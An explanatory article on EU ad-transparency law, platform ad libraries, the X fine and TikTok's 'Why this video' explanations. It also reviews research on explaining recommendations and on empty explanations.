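Article 26 of the act requires platforms to give viewers "meaningful information", available directly from each ad, about the main parameters that determined who would see it. The act's preamble adds that the explanation should cover the main profiling criteria and any way the viewer can change them.

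Article 39 deals with outside scrutiny. It applies to platforms and search engines that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU and that the European Commission has designated as very large. They must keep a searchable public record of every ad while it runs and for a year afterwards. Each entry must include:

- the content of the ad and what it promotes
- the person or company behind it, and whoever paid
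- the dates it ran
- any groups the advertiser aimed at or excluded, and the main parameters it used to do so
- the number of people the ad reached

The entry must not contain personal data about viewers. Under the preamble, it should also include the criteria used to deliver the ad, which would cover choices made by the platform's own software.

ChatGPT will soon come under the same rules. The Commission designated it a very large search engine in August 2026, and it has until the end of December to comply, according to Rijo (2026) in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*.

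### Who never saw the job ad

Suppose a haulage company in Hamburg advertises for drivers. It aims the ad at people aged 25 to 45 and excludes anyone the platform has classed as interested in parenting. A 30-year-old man who sees the ad and opens its notice learns that the company wanted to reach people of his age in Hamburg, so he has no reason to complain. A 52-year-old driver and a 35-year-old mother never see the ad or its notice.

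A complete library entry would list the age range and the exclusion, and a trade union could find them by searching for driving jobs.

The entry could also reveal something the company doesn't know. Suppose the company had aimed the ad at all adults in Hamburg, but the library showed that it reached 18,000 men and 2,000 women. The platform's delivery software would be one obvious explanation. The union would still need a comparison, such as another ad with the same settings, because more men than women may have been using the platform that week.

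The driver and the mother are unlikely to search the library, so they benefit only if someone else searches it, notices the pattern and can act on it.

### What the notices told German users

*A Year Under the DSA* (Benzaamia, El fraihi and colleagues, 2026) was the first study to test both duties across several platforms. The team had 48,511 notices from volunteers in Germany who had installed a browser extension made by the non-profit Who Targets Me. They used the 38,011 Facebook notices, dating back to 2017, to see how Facebook's explanations had changed. To compare platforms, they used 3,500 notices each from Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube, all from September 2024 to March 2025.

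One notice can give several reasons. The researchers called a reason precise if it included a value, such as "aged 18–24", and broad if it only named a category, such as "based on your age".

| Share of all reasons given | Facebook | Instagram | X | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precise | 98.58% | 99.6% | 76.8% | 1.1% |
| About demographics, time or place | 89.1% | 65.5% | 68.9% | 78.2% |
| About interests or activity | 7.9% | 33.2% | 9.3% | 12.7% |

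Meta's two platforms have almost perfect results in the first row, but "aged 18 to 65 and living in Germany" would count as precise there, even though it tells people hardly more than the gym chain's "adults in the United States". Nearly nine in ten of Facebook's reasons were about demographics, time or place, although the team warns that it captured only some of Facebook's notices.

The platforms also differed in whom they held responsible. Instagram attributed 56% of its reasons to the advertiser's choices and 33% to Meta's own inferences. X attributed 88.6% of its reasons to advertisers and never mentioned its algorithm. YouTube did not identify who had made the choice in 84% of its reasons. X and YouTube each also omitted the source of the data in about 85% of their reasons, so a viewer who objected to the use of her data would not know which source to cut off.

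Benzaamia and colleagues rated Instagram's notices the best overall and questioned whether the vaguest ones met the standard in Article 26. Since 2017, Facebook's notices had improved by separating the advertiser's choices from Meta's, but they had become vaguer about the source of the data.

### Four people search for a rental car

The researchers could not tell from the wording of a notice whether it was true, so they tested notices on YouTube using ads that advertisers tie to search terms. For example, a search for "rent a car" brings up an ad for a rental company. This targeting works on a new account, whereas targeting by interests requires an account with a history.

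The same 60 searches were run from four test profiles. One was not logged in, one was logged in with ad personalisation off, one had personalisation on but search history off, and one had both on. Eleven ads appeared for all four profiles, each with the same campaign and link across profiles.

The profile with both settings on got notices that gave its search terms as a reason for the ads. The notices for the other three profiles mentioned only the time of day and their general location.

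All four probably got the ads because of their searches, since Google had little else to go on. If so, people who switch off personalisation get a less faithful explanation than people who leave it on, and could easily conclude that Google had ignored their searches. The cause may be innocent, for example if the software that writes the notices looks for search terms in a saved history, which these profiles didn't have. Eleven ads is a small sample, and the test doesn't cover ads that YouTube chooses by interest.

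### Where notices and libraries disagree

The team then looked up the ads in the public libraries of Google, X and Meta and checked whether each reason a viewer had seen also appeared there. Overall, 46.5% of the attributes shown to viewers were missing from Google's library and 28.9% from X's. For Meta, the figure calculated from the study's counts is about 28%. The gaps were much larger for some kinds of targeting than for others.

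| Reason shown to the viewer | Missing from Google's library | Missing from X's library | Missing from Meta's library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Age, gender and other demographics | No cases | 0.4% | 0% |
| Time of day | 100% | No cases | No cases |
| Interests | 41.8% | 68.1% | 100% |
| Customer lists | 0% (one case) | 93.0% | 100% |
| Similarity to other customers or followers | 100% | 99.3% | 100% |
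| Earlier contact with the advertiser | No cases | 67.9% | 100% |

Google's overall figure makes its library look worse than it is, since nearly two-thirds of the missing attributes were the time of day, which few people would worry about. X's figure understates the problem, because its library nearly always included age and location but left out about 88% of the reasons in the last four rows, which are the ones that single people out. Meta's library publishes only age, gender and location, so all other attributes were missing.

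Some of the numbers are uncertain. The researchers could match only 189 YouTube ads to Google's library with confidence, because nothing in a notice links to the library entry. X's library lists words such as "computer games" without labelling them as interests or keywords, so the team sorted them by rules of thumb and may have misclassified some. The researchers also can't tell from a mismatch alone whether the notice or the library is wrong.

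Of 351 Facebook ads with a valid identification number, 170 were missing from Meta's library, although they had run less than a year earlier. On Instagram, 39 of 438 were missing.

The team also bought a YouTube ad in France. It chose only a location, which Google requires, and let Google's software optimise the audience. Google's library then listed location, demographic information and contextual signals as the advertiser's choices. If the haulage company's ad had an entry like this, the union would blame the company for a selection that Google's software may have made. This evidence comes from a single campaign. The researchers wanted to repeat the test on X, but X had still not approved them as advertisers after several months.

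### The fine against X

Researchers had criticised ad libraries well before this. Benzaamia and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Edelson, Lauinger and McCoy, which showed that advertisers could easily manipulate the disclosures in Facebook's library or avoid having their ads classed as political. For *Full Disclosure* (2024), the Mozilla Foundation and the research company CheckFirst tested the largest platforms' libraries ahead of that year's European elections and found none of them adequate for systematic auditing.

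X's library was unusually slow in that test, and the Commission used the results in its case against the company. On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for the failings of its ad library and two other breaches, the first fine under the DSA. The Commission did not publish its reasons, but the US House Judiciary Committee released them in January 2026 (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*).

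According to the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025), anyone searching X's library had to enter an advertiser, one country and a period. Someone looking for job ads that exclude parents would therefore have to guess the employer first. Every search took at least three minutes and twenty seconds, even if it found nothing. The web page checked every two seconds whether the report was ready, and X's system delivered it only after the hundredth check. When the Commission's technicians sent the hundred checks in quick succession, they got the report within seconds. At the normal speed, looking up one advertiser in all 27 member states would take an hour and a half.

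X's ad library was also incomplete. A French researcher drew a random sample of 250 ads that X had shown to 151 users in France and found only 58% of them in the library. The main reason was that ads from suspended or deleted accounts had disappeared, and those accounts are probably more likely than most to have run ads worth investigating. For ads that were still listed, X provided a link to the post, which the advertiser could delete or change.

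X replied that the law did not define terms such as "searchable" and that the Commission had never issued the guidelines Article 39 allows for. Independent auditors had found that X complied. X denied slowing the tool on purpose and cited technical constraints. It also argued that the French sample was too small and that Mozilla's test had confirmed the library's accuracy.

The sample of 250 ads seems large enough for its purpose. The margin of error is roughly six percentage points, perhaps somewhat more because many of the ads came from the same users, so the library cannot be nearly complete. Mozilla and CheckFirst had looked up only ten ads, one day after a user saw them, and would have missed any that disappeared later. X has a stronger argument about the guidelines, because the Commission only began collecting evidence for them on 4 November 2026, with a deadline of 2 December, according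 to The Brussels Times' *EU seeks input on ad data rules to fight scams and disinformation* (2026).

X's owners have challenged the fine in the EU's General Court, calling the investigation "incomplete and superficial", according to Brussels Signal's *Musk’s X to challenge €120 million DSA fine in top European court* (2026). X has also promised better search, faster responses and more information about each ad. The European Commission gave it six months from July 2026 to make these changes, after which an outside auditor will check them, according to *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). The board of national regulators that advises the Commission had judged the plan insufficient, mainly because of the audit arrangements.

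### TikTok's commitments and the other libraries

The Commission found in May 2025 that TikTok's ad library probably broke the law. In December it accepted binding five-year commitments from TikTok, which avoided a fine. The company agreed to show each ad as users saw it, including the links, and to update the library within 24 hours. It also agreed to publish advertisers' targeting criteria and the gender, age group and country of the people reached, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission accepted TikTok's commitments on advertising transparency under Digital Services Act*.

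TikTok had between two and twelve months to carry out each of its promises. The Austrian research institute ÖIAT tested four ad libraries for *Stress Testing Advertising Repositories* (2026) and found that TikTok had carried out none of these promises by April 2026. If the deadlines were counted from December 2025, TikTok had already missed the first one. The last would fall in December 2026, so the test was too early to show whether TikTok would keep the rest of its promises.

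ÖIAT found that none of the four libraries complied fully, though Meta's came closest. Google's could not be searched by content and gave reach only in wide bands, such as 1,000 to 10,000 people. Most of the ads the testers saw on Snapchat were not in its library. All four let advertisers enter any name for who paid for an ad, although Google and Meta verify the identity of some advertisers.

A union investigating the Hamburg driving job could find the ad on Meta by keyword and see the age range, but not the exclusion of people interested in parenting. On Google, it would need to know the company's name, and would then learn only that "demographic information" had been used. X publishes excluded groups, but until it changes its search tool, the union would need the company's name there too.

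### Political ads disappear from the largest platforms

The EU requires more detail about political ads under a separate regulation, which has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Each ad needs a notice stating who sponsored it, what the ad and the wider campaign cost, and whether the money came from inside the EU. The regulation also limits how advertisers may target people. The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026) reports that on 12 October 2026 the Commission opened a pilot library for these notices, which publishers can use voluntarily.

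By then the two largest sellers of online ads had stopped carrying political ads in the EU. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta in July 2025. Both complained of legal uncertainty, with some justification, because the definition of a political ad covers ads about issues as well as candidates. The European Parliament's *Challenges of implementation of the regulation on political advertising* (2026) warns that this broad definition creates uncertainty and may encourage platforms to avoid the risk altogether.

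Hungary's election of 12 April 2026 was an early test of what happens when official political advertising ends. *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026), a monitoring report by the civil liberties group Liberties, followed the campaign on Meta's services, TikTok and YouTube. It found that the change "did not reduce online attempts to influence" voters. One campaign isn't conclusive, but it illustrates a weakness of any ad library. The library can record the sponsor and cost of an ad that a party pays for, but it has no entry for the same message spread through ordinary posts, which also lack the notice voters would see on an ad.

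The Commission met platforms and other interested groups in November 2026 to review the regulation's first year.

### What outsiders have changed by searching

Many of the documented improvements are to the libraries. These repairs help later researchers but don't change which ads people see. X fixed its broken download links in October 2023 after Who Targets Me and CheckFirst pointed out the fault, though the outage lasted at least ten days. Snapchat fixed one problem in its library after the research group AI Forensics got in touch, but left others unresolved, according to *Snapchat's EU ad repository may breach DSA transparency rules, researchers say* (Brandstätter, 2026).

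In April 2024, AI Forensics reported that disinformation campaigns, probably of Russian origin, were running ads on Facebook and Instagram ahead of the European elections. The European Commission later used this study to show why searchable ad libraries are useful, because nobody could have found the same campaigns in X's library without already knowing the advertisers. Within weeks of the report, the Commission opened proceedings against Meta over deceptive advertising and political content. They were still open two years later, according to ÖIAT.

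Japanese regulators got a much faster response. They were searching Meta's library for scams, such as fake celebrity endorsements, and Meta feared that Japan would force it to verify every advertiser. According to internal documents described in Reuters' *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026), Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan were using to find scam ads, ran the same searches repeatedly, and deleted the suspicious ads that came up. The searches soon turned up fewer than 100 such ads in a week, and none on the last four days. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent ads were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the verification rule.

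Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, told Reuters that this was not misleading, because the company removed the ads from its platforms as well as from the library. People in Japan did see fewer scams as a result. But regulators, who check the platform on the public's behalf, could wrongly conclude from their searches that the problem was solved. If there were 1,000 scam ads and the regulators' keywords found 100 of them, Meta could delete those 100 and the searches would find nothing while 900 remained. According to the documents, Meta later added the tactic to a "general global playbook" for dealing with regulators elsewhere, including in Europe.

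Taiwan required Meta to verify all advertisers and threatened a fine of $180,000 for each unverified scam ad. Its digital ministry says that investment scam ads fell by 96%, although it also introduced other measures, including its own software for scanning ads. In tests in Taiwan and other places with such rules, Meta found that verification alone immediately cut scam ads by up to 29%. It also found that its system showed many of the blocked ads to people in other countries instead.

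## TikTok's "Why this video" and explanations of recommendations

Ad libraries leave out ordinary posts, although these make up most of a social media feed. On TikTok, which has more than a billion users, people spend most of their time on the For You feed, where a recommender system chooses the videos. A viewer who wonders why she got a particular video can open the share panel and tap a question mark called "Why this video". TikTok's *Learn why a video is recommended For You* (2022) lists four kinds of reason she might find there:

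- her own activity, such as videos she watched, liked or shared, comments she posted and things she searched for
- accounts she follows or that TikTok suggests to her
- that the video is recent and from her region
- that the video is popular in her region

### How TikTok ranks videos

TikTok describes the ranking process in more detail elsewhere. It says the system first retrieves many videos that have passed moderation. Machine-learning models then predict how the viewer will react to each one, including how likely she is to like, share, comment on, finish or skip it. The system combines these predictions into one score per video and puts the highest-scoring videos first. It replaces some videos that are too similar to others nearby, for example because they use the same sound, and applies extra rules, such as including creators from the viewer's region.

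Other large platforms also rank posts mainly by predicted reactions. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, they generally use a weighted average of several kinds of engagement. YouTube predicts how long someone will watch. Less is known about TikTok, but it appears to combine likes, comments and play time.

Suppose TikTok used this formula, with weights invented for the example:

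score = 1 × P(finish) + 3 × P(like) + 10 × P(comment) − 1 × P(skip)

Lena watches a lot of cooking videos, and the system is choosing between a pasta recipe and a video of two chefs arguing about whether carbonara should contain cream.

| | Finish | Like | Comment | Skip | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 60% | 10% | 1% | 20% | 0.80 |
| Argument | 40% | 5% | 6% | 30% | 0.85 |

Lena sees the argument video, although she is more likely to finish and to like the recipe video. The explanation "You watched similar videos" would be true of both. The argument ranked higher because the system predicted that she might comment on it and because TikTok gives comments a high weight. If comments had a weight of 8 instead of 10, the recipe would have scored higher, at 0.78 to 0.73. None of TikTok's four kinds of reason covers its choice of weights.

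They also leave out other people's behaviour. If another user has engaged with two of the same videos as Lena, the system may predict that she will like a third video that user engaged with. A recommendation can therefore depend partly on what a stranger did, and "Why this video" has no category for that.

### The account that never commented

Researchers who set up their own test accounts on TikTok can know everything those accounts have done, although nobody outside the company knows what its ranking system has calculated.

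Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, used automated accounts, often called sock puppets, to check TikTok's explanations. Some accounts liked videos, shared them or followed creators, and others did none of these things. The researchers collected the videos TikTok recommended and any explanations it gave, then compared the stated reasons with each account's activity and with information about the videos.

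TikTok included "You commented on similar videos" in its explanations for 34% of the videos it recommended to one account. The account had never posted a comment, so that can't have been a real reason for the recommendations. Mousavi and colleagues found many other explanations that did not match what the accounts had done.

They also found that every explanation contained some generic reasons, such as "This video is popular in your country". These reasons may well be true, and popularity may have helped put the video in Lena's feed. But millions of other videos are popular too, so she would still not know why she was shown this one.

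The 34% is the rate of one false reason on one account, not TikTok's overall error rate. The overall rate could be higher, because this kind of test detects only reasons that contradict an account's behaviour. If an account has liked ten cat videos and TikTok explains another cat video with "You liked similar videos", the reason passes the test even if the likes had no effect on the ranking.

It is not clear why the explanations cited comments that viewers had never made. TikTok's models predict whether someone will comment, so the software that writes the reasons may have reported a high predicted chance of commenting as a past comment. It may also have used one stock sentence for a whole category of activity. A viewer who has never commented would notice either of these simple mistakes at once, but one who comments now and then would probably believe the explanation.

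### Why audits of TikTok go out of date

Mousavi's team must have collected its data between December 2022, when TikTok introduced the feature, and May 2024, when the paper came out. TikTok may have changed the explanations since then.

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) found that such results quickly become outdated. They tried to repeat two other audits, which had measured how much a user's location, watching, liking and following affect the feed. The published code for one was incomplete, and the link to the other's code didn't work. TikTok's web page had changed so much that the team had to rewrite the software, and TikTok banned 20 of their accounts during or after the study. The work took about nine person-months.

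When they ran the new version in January and February 2025, some results were different. Watching now had the strongest effect on the feed, especially if an account played a video several times, whereas the earlier audits had found that following a creator had the strongest effect. For two accounts that behaved identically, the average similarity of their feeds, measured by shared hashtags, was 10%, down from 35% in the older study.

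Some of these differences may come from the methods rather than from TikTok. When Mosnar and colleagues used a looser measure of similarity, a user's country seemed to matter much less. They also requested the accounts' data from TikTok under the GDPR and found that most of the likes and follows were missing, as they were for ordinary accounts used only through the website. If TikTok's recommender system never received those likes, an audit that used the website could not have measured their effect.

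The team did not retest the explanations, so nobody has shown that Mousavi's result was wrong or that TikTok has fixed the problem. The finding about comments is also more reliable than most because it does not depend on a measure of similarity. An account with no comments has not commented on similar videos, however similarity is defined. Missing records can't explain the finding either, since they would make an account look less active than it was. The 34% is good evidence that TikTok gave people false reasons around 2023, but weak evidence of how often it does so in late 2026.

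### Article 27 of the Digital Services Act

European law does not require TikTok to explain individual videos. Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires platforms to give viewers information about each ad, but Article 27, which covers recommender systems, only requires them to describe the system in their terms and conditions. The description must set out the main parameters in plain language, including the most significant criteria and the reasons for their relative importance.

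In the carbonara example, a good description under Article 27 would let Lena learn that TikTok gives predicted comments a lot of weight, and why, which is more than she can learn from "Why this video". But she would have to look for it in the terms and conditions, and it would not mention carbonara. TikTok's public overview of its system lists many signals but not how much each one counts, so a platform that put only a list like that in its terms would probably not satisfy Article 27.

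Article 27 also requires the terms to describe any options people have for changing the main parameters. If a platform offers several ways of ordering posts, it must let people switch between them at any time, directly from the part of the service where the ranking appears. Under Article 38, the largest platforms must offer at least one option that is not based on profiling.

"This video is popular in your country" tells Lena almost nothing about her personalised feed, but it would be a nearly complete explanation for someone who has switched to a feed of popular videos, because that feed's ranking is simple enough to describe in one sentence.

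Article 27 governs the general description of how recommendations work, so a regulator could use it more easily against vague terms than against a false reason given for a single video.

### Seven aims that can conflict

Researchers studied how to explain film and book recommendations long before TikTok existed. In *A Survey of Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2007), Nava Tintarev and Judith Masthoff separated seven aims for these explanations that earlier work had often mixed together.

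| Aim | What the explanation should do |
|---|---|
| Transparency | Show how the system works |
| Scrutability | Let people tell the system it is wrong |
| Trust | Increase people's confidence in the system |
| Effectiveness | Help people make good choices |
| Persuasiveness | Convince people to try or buy the item |
| Efficiency | Help people choose faster |
| Satisfaction | Make the system more pleasant to use |

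Designers can't maximise all of these at once. A full explanation of the ranking formula would be transparent, but it would take Lena longer to read than the video takes to watch. If TikTok told her "we chose this argument because you might join in", she would understand the system better and might trust it less. To make the system scrutable, TikTok must give Lena a way to correct it as well as a true reason. Anyone using the account that never commented could see that TikTok's reason was false, but noticing this did not remove the reason.

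The conflict between persuasiveness and effectiveness matters most to the viewer. A platform that earns money when people watch has reason to prefer explanations that make a video look good, but viewers benefit from explanations that sometimes put them off watching.

Satisfaction can also conflict with effectiveness. In a later set of four studies, on films and cameras, Tintarev and Masthoff (2012) compared descriptions with and without the features each person cared about. They expected the personalised descriptions to help people judge the items. People sometimes liked these descriptions better, but judged the items less accurately. For example, someone may like reading that a film stars their favourite actor, but still not know whether the film is good.

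### Explanations that win acceptance

*Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000), by Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl, reports the best-known early experiment on how persuasive explanations of recommendations are. The researchers worked with MovieLens, a website that recommended films using collaborative filtering, which predicts what someone will like from the ratings of people with similar taste. They showed 78 users 21 explanations for a recommended film whose title they had hidden. The users rated how likely they were to go and see it, from 1 to 7.

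| Explanation | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of similar users' ratings, grouped into good, middling and bad | 5.25 |
| How often MovieLens had been right for this user before | 5.19 |
| Detailed description of the process | 4.64 |
| No explanation | About 4.5 |
| The film's average rating among all users | 3.94 |

Suppose MovieLens recommends a submarine drama to Lena. The kind of chart that did best in the experiment might show that 23 of the 30 people most like her gave it four or five stars, 4 gave it three, and 3 gave it one or two. She can take this in at a glance, and it makes her want to see the film. A description of how the system found those 30 people would be more transparent, but explanations of that sort did hardly better than no explanation.

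The users never watched the film, so a high rating shows only that the explanation was convincing. MovieLens's record of past success would also be the same for every film it recommended to Lena, so it could help her decide how far to trust the site, but not whether she would enjoy a three-hour film set in a submarine. Herlocker and his co-authors also explored whether explanations helped people make better decisions, but could not show that they did.

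### Explanations that help people judge

Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney took up that problem in *Explaining Recommendations* (2005), whose subtitle is *Satisfaction vs. Promotion*. They argued that a good explanation should lead people to expect what they will actually think of the item. Their experiment used books. Each of 34 participants saw an explanation without the title or author and guessed how they would rate the book. They then got full information about the same book and rated it again. For each book, the researchers calculated:

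error = rating after the explanation − rating after full information

A positive error means the explanation oversold the book, and a negative one means it undersold it. If explanations oversell one book by two stars and undersell the next by two, the average error is zero, so Bilgic and Mooney also checked whether the two ratings rose and fell together.

Researchers compared three ways of explaining a book recommendation: a chart of similar readers' ratings, a list of the words in the book's description that had counted most, and a list of the reader's own earlier ratings that had counted most. The chart, the type of explanation that had done best with MovieLens users, made people overestimate the books. The keywords and earlier ratings gave them a more accurate idea of the books.

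This makes sense because a system that recommends what similar people liked will have a favorable chart for nearly every recommendation. The chart therefore can't help anyone choose among them.

For the submarine film, the keywords might be "submarine", "war", "slow" and "subtitles". If Lena sees the chart, she expects to give the film 4.5 stars. If she sees the keywords instead, she remembers how she feels about slow films and expects to give it 3.5. If she then watches it and gives it 3 stars, her estimate from the chart was 1.5 stars too high and her estimate from the keywords was 0.5 too high. The keywords are less persuasive, but they might keep her from watching a film she wouldn't enjoy much.

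The experiment is limited because its participants only read about the books. Tintarev and Masthoff's later studies included some ratings people gave after trying the item. Such ratings are easier to collect for a 20-second video than for a film. Viewers finish a video that short before they would think of opening an explanation, so "Why this video" can't do much to help Lena choose whether to watch, though it could help her decide whether she wants more videos like it.

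### Reasons written by a language model

A language model can write a friendlier explanation than a chart or a list of keywords. Given Lena's viewing history and a plot summary, it could tell her that the submarine film has the same quiet tension as a thriller she loved. But it could write an equally fluent explanation for almost any film, whether or not the thriller affected the recommendation.

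Recommender systems had this problem before language models did. One established technique is to run a simple recommender alongside a complex one. If both pick the same film, the system shows the user the simple recommender's reason, such as "people who liked this also liked that". Users tend to accept these explanations, which may be useful descriptions of the film. But they are not necessarily faithful to how the complex recommender chose, because the two systems can pick the same film for different reasons.

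In *Leveraging ChatGPT for Automated Human-centered Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2024), Silva and colleagues asked people what they thought of ChatGPT's recommendations and explanations. People found personalised explanations more effective than generic ones when they did not already know the item. That is encouraging for a viewer facing an unfamiliar film, but "effective" here means that people thought the explanation would help them. Most studies of language models' explanations seem to measure only such opinions. To find out whether an explanation had informed people or just persuaded them, researchers would need to ask them again after the film, as Bilgic and Mooney's formula requires.

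Alam, Rehman and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the “Why”*, showed 120 people example explanations from Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X. Participants were generally satisfied, though many doubted that the platforms fully disclose how their algorithms work. People who knew more about algorithms gave higher ratings, and their knowledge mattered more than the platform or the style of explanation. Alam and colleagues conclude that better design isn't enough on its own and that users need to understand algorithms better.

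The doubts were reasonable, given what Mousavi's team had found. Someone judging an example such as "You commented on similar videos" can rate its clarity, but can't check it against their own comments. A false explanation can therefore do well in such a study.

### Asking for fewer videos on a topic

Lena may care less about why she gets cooking videos than about how to stop them. TikTok lets people mark a video "Not interested", filter out keywords or refresh the whole feed, and they don't need to know anything about the ranking to do so.

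Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, tested the "Not interested" button on the mobile app using three topics, cooking, fitness and sports betting. For each topic, an automated account searched for it and watched 25 of the results, then went through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the rest. Sports betting made up 89 of the 200 videos shown to the sports betting account, compared with 3 for an account that skipped everything.

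The researchers then copied the account's viewing history to new accounts, so they could treat identical viewers differently. In a first test on cooking, they gave each treatment to two accounts, which together saw 400 videos. The accounts that kept watching cooking videos got about 122 of them, those that skipped them got 64, and those that marked them "Not interested" got 19, which was not significantly different from the number for accounts with no interest in cooking.

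Kaplan and colleagues then ran the full experiment five times for each topic. In its last phase, some accounts stopped objecting and watched videos on the topic again. The researchers counted a relapse if such an account got significantly more of these videos than an account that kept objecting.

| Topic | Runs where "Not interested" worked better than skipping | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
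|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Relapse" is a slightly loaded word for the cooking accounts, because a person who starts watching recipes to the end again may have changed her mind, and the feed would be right to show her more. The same response is more worrying for someone trying to give up betting, who may watch a few betting videos in a weak moment and then get many more. The experiment did not test what happens when people stop pressing the button but keep skipping the videos, so it does not show that the effect wears off by itself.

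The button did much better here than Meta's "See less" did in Castleman and Korolova's study, but the tests were very different. Kaplan's automated accounts used the button on every video on the topic, which few real viewers would do, while Castleman and Korolova's participants changed one setting. Many TikTok users say that "Not interested" doesn't work, and Kaplan and her co-authors accept that a measurable drop may still disappoint someone who wanted the videos to stop.

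The button is also easy to miss because it appears only when people press and hold the video or open the share menu, which also contains "Why this video". When Kaplan's team needed information about each video, it avoided opening that menu because TikTok might treat this as a sign of interest. If TikTok does, Lena could be shown more videos on a topic after opening the menu to find out why she was seeing them.

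The button could be more useful if the explanation named something she could change. Mosnar's results suggest that watching a video strongly affects what TikTok recommends, and people may not realise that watching an annoying video to the end counts as a sign of interest. A message such as "You watched 14 cooking videos to the end this week", with a button to see fewer, would show her which habit to break. She could also check it against her own memory, which she can't do with "popular in your country".

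Refreshing the feed does not delete any data from TikTok's servers, according to an expert interviewed by the Mozilla Foundation. TikTok shows new topics for a while and can later return to the old ones. Someone who refreshed her feed to avoid betting videos might see them again later, and she could not learn from any of TikTok's four kinds of reason that they came back because of what she watched before the refresh.

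## Experiments with empty and false explanations

An empty reason such as "This video is popular in your country" may make a TikTok viewer more satisfied with her feed. Researchers can test for such false reassurance by giving some people an empty reason, some a real one and some none, a method psychologists first used in an experiment at a photocopier.

### The copying machine

*The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action* (Langer, Blank and Chanowitz, 1978) describes an experiment with 120 adults at the City University of New York. An experimenter waited in the library until someone was about to use the copying machine, then asked to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, some an empty one ("because I have to make copies") and some a real one ("because I'm in a rush"). The favour counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the other person, and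 large if the experimenter had more.

| Let the experimenter go first | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small favour | 60% (9 of 15) | 93% (14 of 15) | 94% (15 of 16) |
| Large favour | 24% (6 of 25) | 24% (6 of 25) | 42% (10 of 24) |

Langer and her co-authors concluded that people follow a script for small requests, agreeing if they are given any reason, but pay attention to the reason when agreeing would inconvenience them. When the favour was large, the empty reason made people no more likely to agree. More people agreed when given the real reason, but that difference was not quite statistically significant.

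The famous result in the first row rests on a difference of five people, 14 versus 9. The statistician Andrew Gelman, in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), puts the effect at 33 percentage points with a standard error of 14, so the true figure could plausibly be from about 5 to 60. For small and large favours together, 37.5% of people agreed without a reason, 50% with an empty one and 62.5% with a real one. Gelman complains that popular writers cite the study as proof that an empty reason works as well as a real one, but these totals don't support that claim.

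Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In Folkes's *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), people at copying machines agreed less often when they heard "because I don't want to wait" than when they heard "because I feel really sick", which suggests they were listening to the reason. Two of Folkes's studies, with 42 and 96 people, failed to reproduce the 1978 result, although they used different wording. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not. That fits the results in their table but is a much weaker claim than the one that made the study famous.

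Scott Key and colleagues later replicated the experiment with 129 students, according to *Would you give way at the photocopier?* (2009), a blog post that gives no compliance rates. Students who enjoyed thinking hard gave way as often as the rest. The consultancy Irrational Labs describes a 2018 trial in which researchers sent teenagers daily text messages reminding them to wear an activity monitor. Adding "Because your participation is precious" to the messages did not make the teenagers wear the monitor any longer.

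### The diet app

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tried the same idea with software. They asked 30 people with IT backgrounds to use a diet app to plan meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and liked salad least of all foods. For lunch, the app recommended a salad and offered two alternatives.

Ten people got no explanations. Another ten got empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm." The last ten learned that the app used the mother's details to work out her calorie and nutritional needs. They also learned how certain the app was of a recommendation.

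| Number of people out of 10 who | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Said they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it processed the data | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

Groups of ten are too small to show much, and Eiband and colleagues described their results without testing them for significance. If the empty explanation had no effect and 4 of the 20 people in the first two groups would have picked the salad anyway, chance would put all four in the same group about 9% of the time. The tie between the empty and real explanations is even weaker evidence, since with 4 out of 10 in both groups the true rates could still differ by about 40 percentage points in either direction. The differences in stated trust are larger and harder to attribute to chance.

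The wording of the empty explanation for the meals is also a problem. It stated that "you will reach the best result with the recommendation" because the algorithm had calculated it. This gives no real reason, but it does promise the best result, and the group without explanations apparently never saw that promise. All four people who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to the promise and not to the word "because".

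The "real" explanations weren't faithful either. The app was a mock-up with prepared recommendations, so they described calculations that it had never made.

### Pupils who noticed the empty explanation

*Explaining Recommendations in E-Learning*, by Ooge, Kato and Verbert, describes a similar test with 37 pupils aged 13 to 18 on a website that recommended maths exercises. Twelve pupils got a real explanation after each of five exercises. They read that the next exercise matched their level and saw an estimate of how many attempts they would need, along with a chart of how many their peers had needed. Another twelve read only that the website's algorithm had calculated the recommendation, and thirteen got no explanation.

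In a questionnaire afterwards, pupils given the real explanation scored significantly higher on a combined measure of trust than those given the empty explanation or none. The empty explanation did no better than none. But the measure included how transparent the website seemed, so the higher score partly reflected having received more information. Pupils given the real explanation also rated the website as more competent, which is better evidence of trust. The three groups did not differ significantly on a single direct question about how much they trusted the recommendations.

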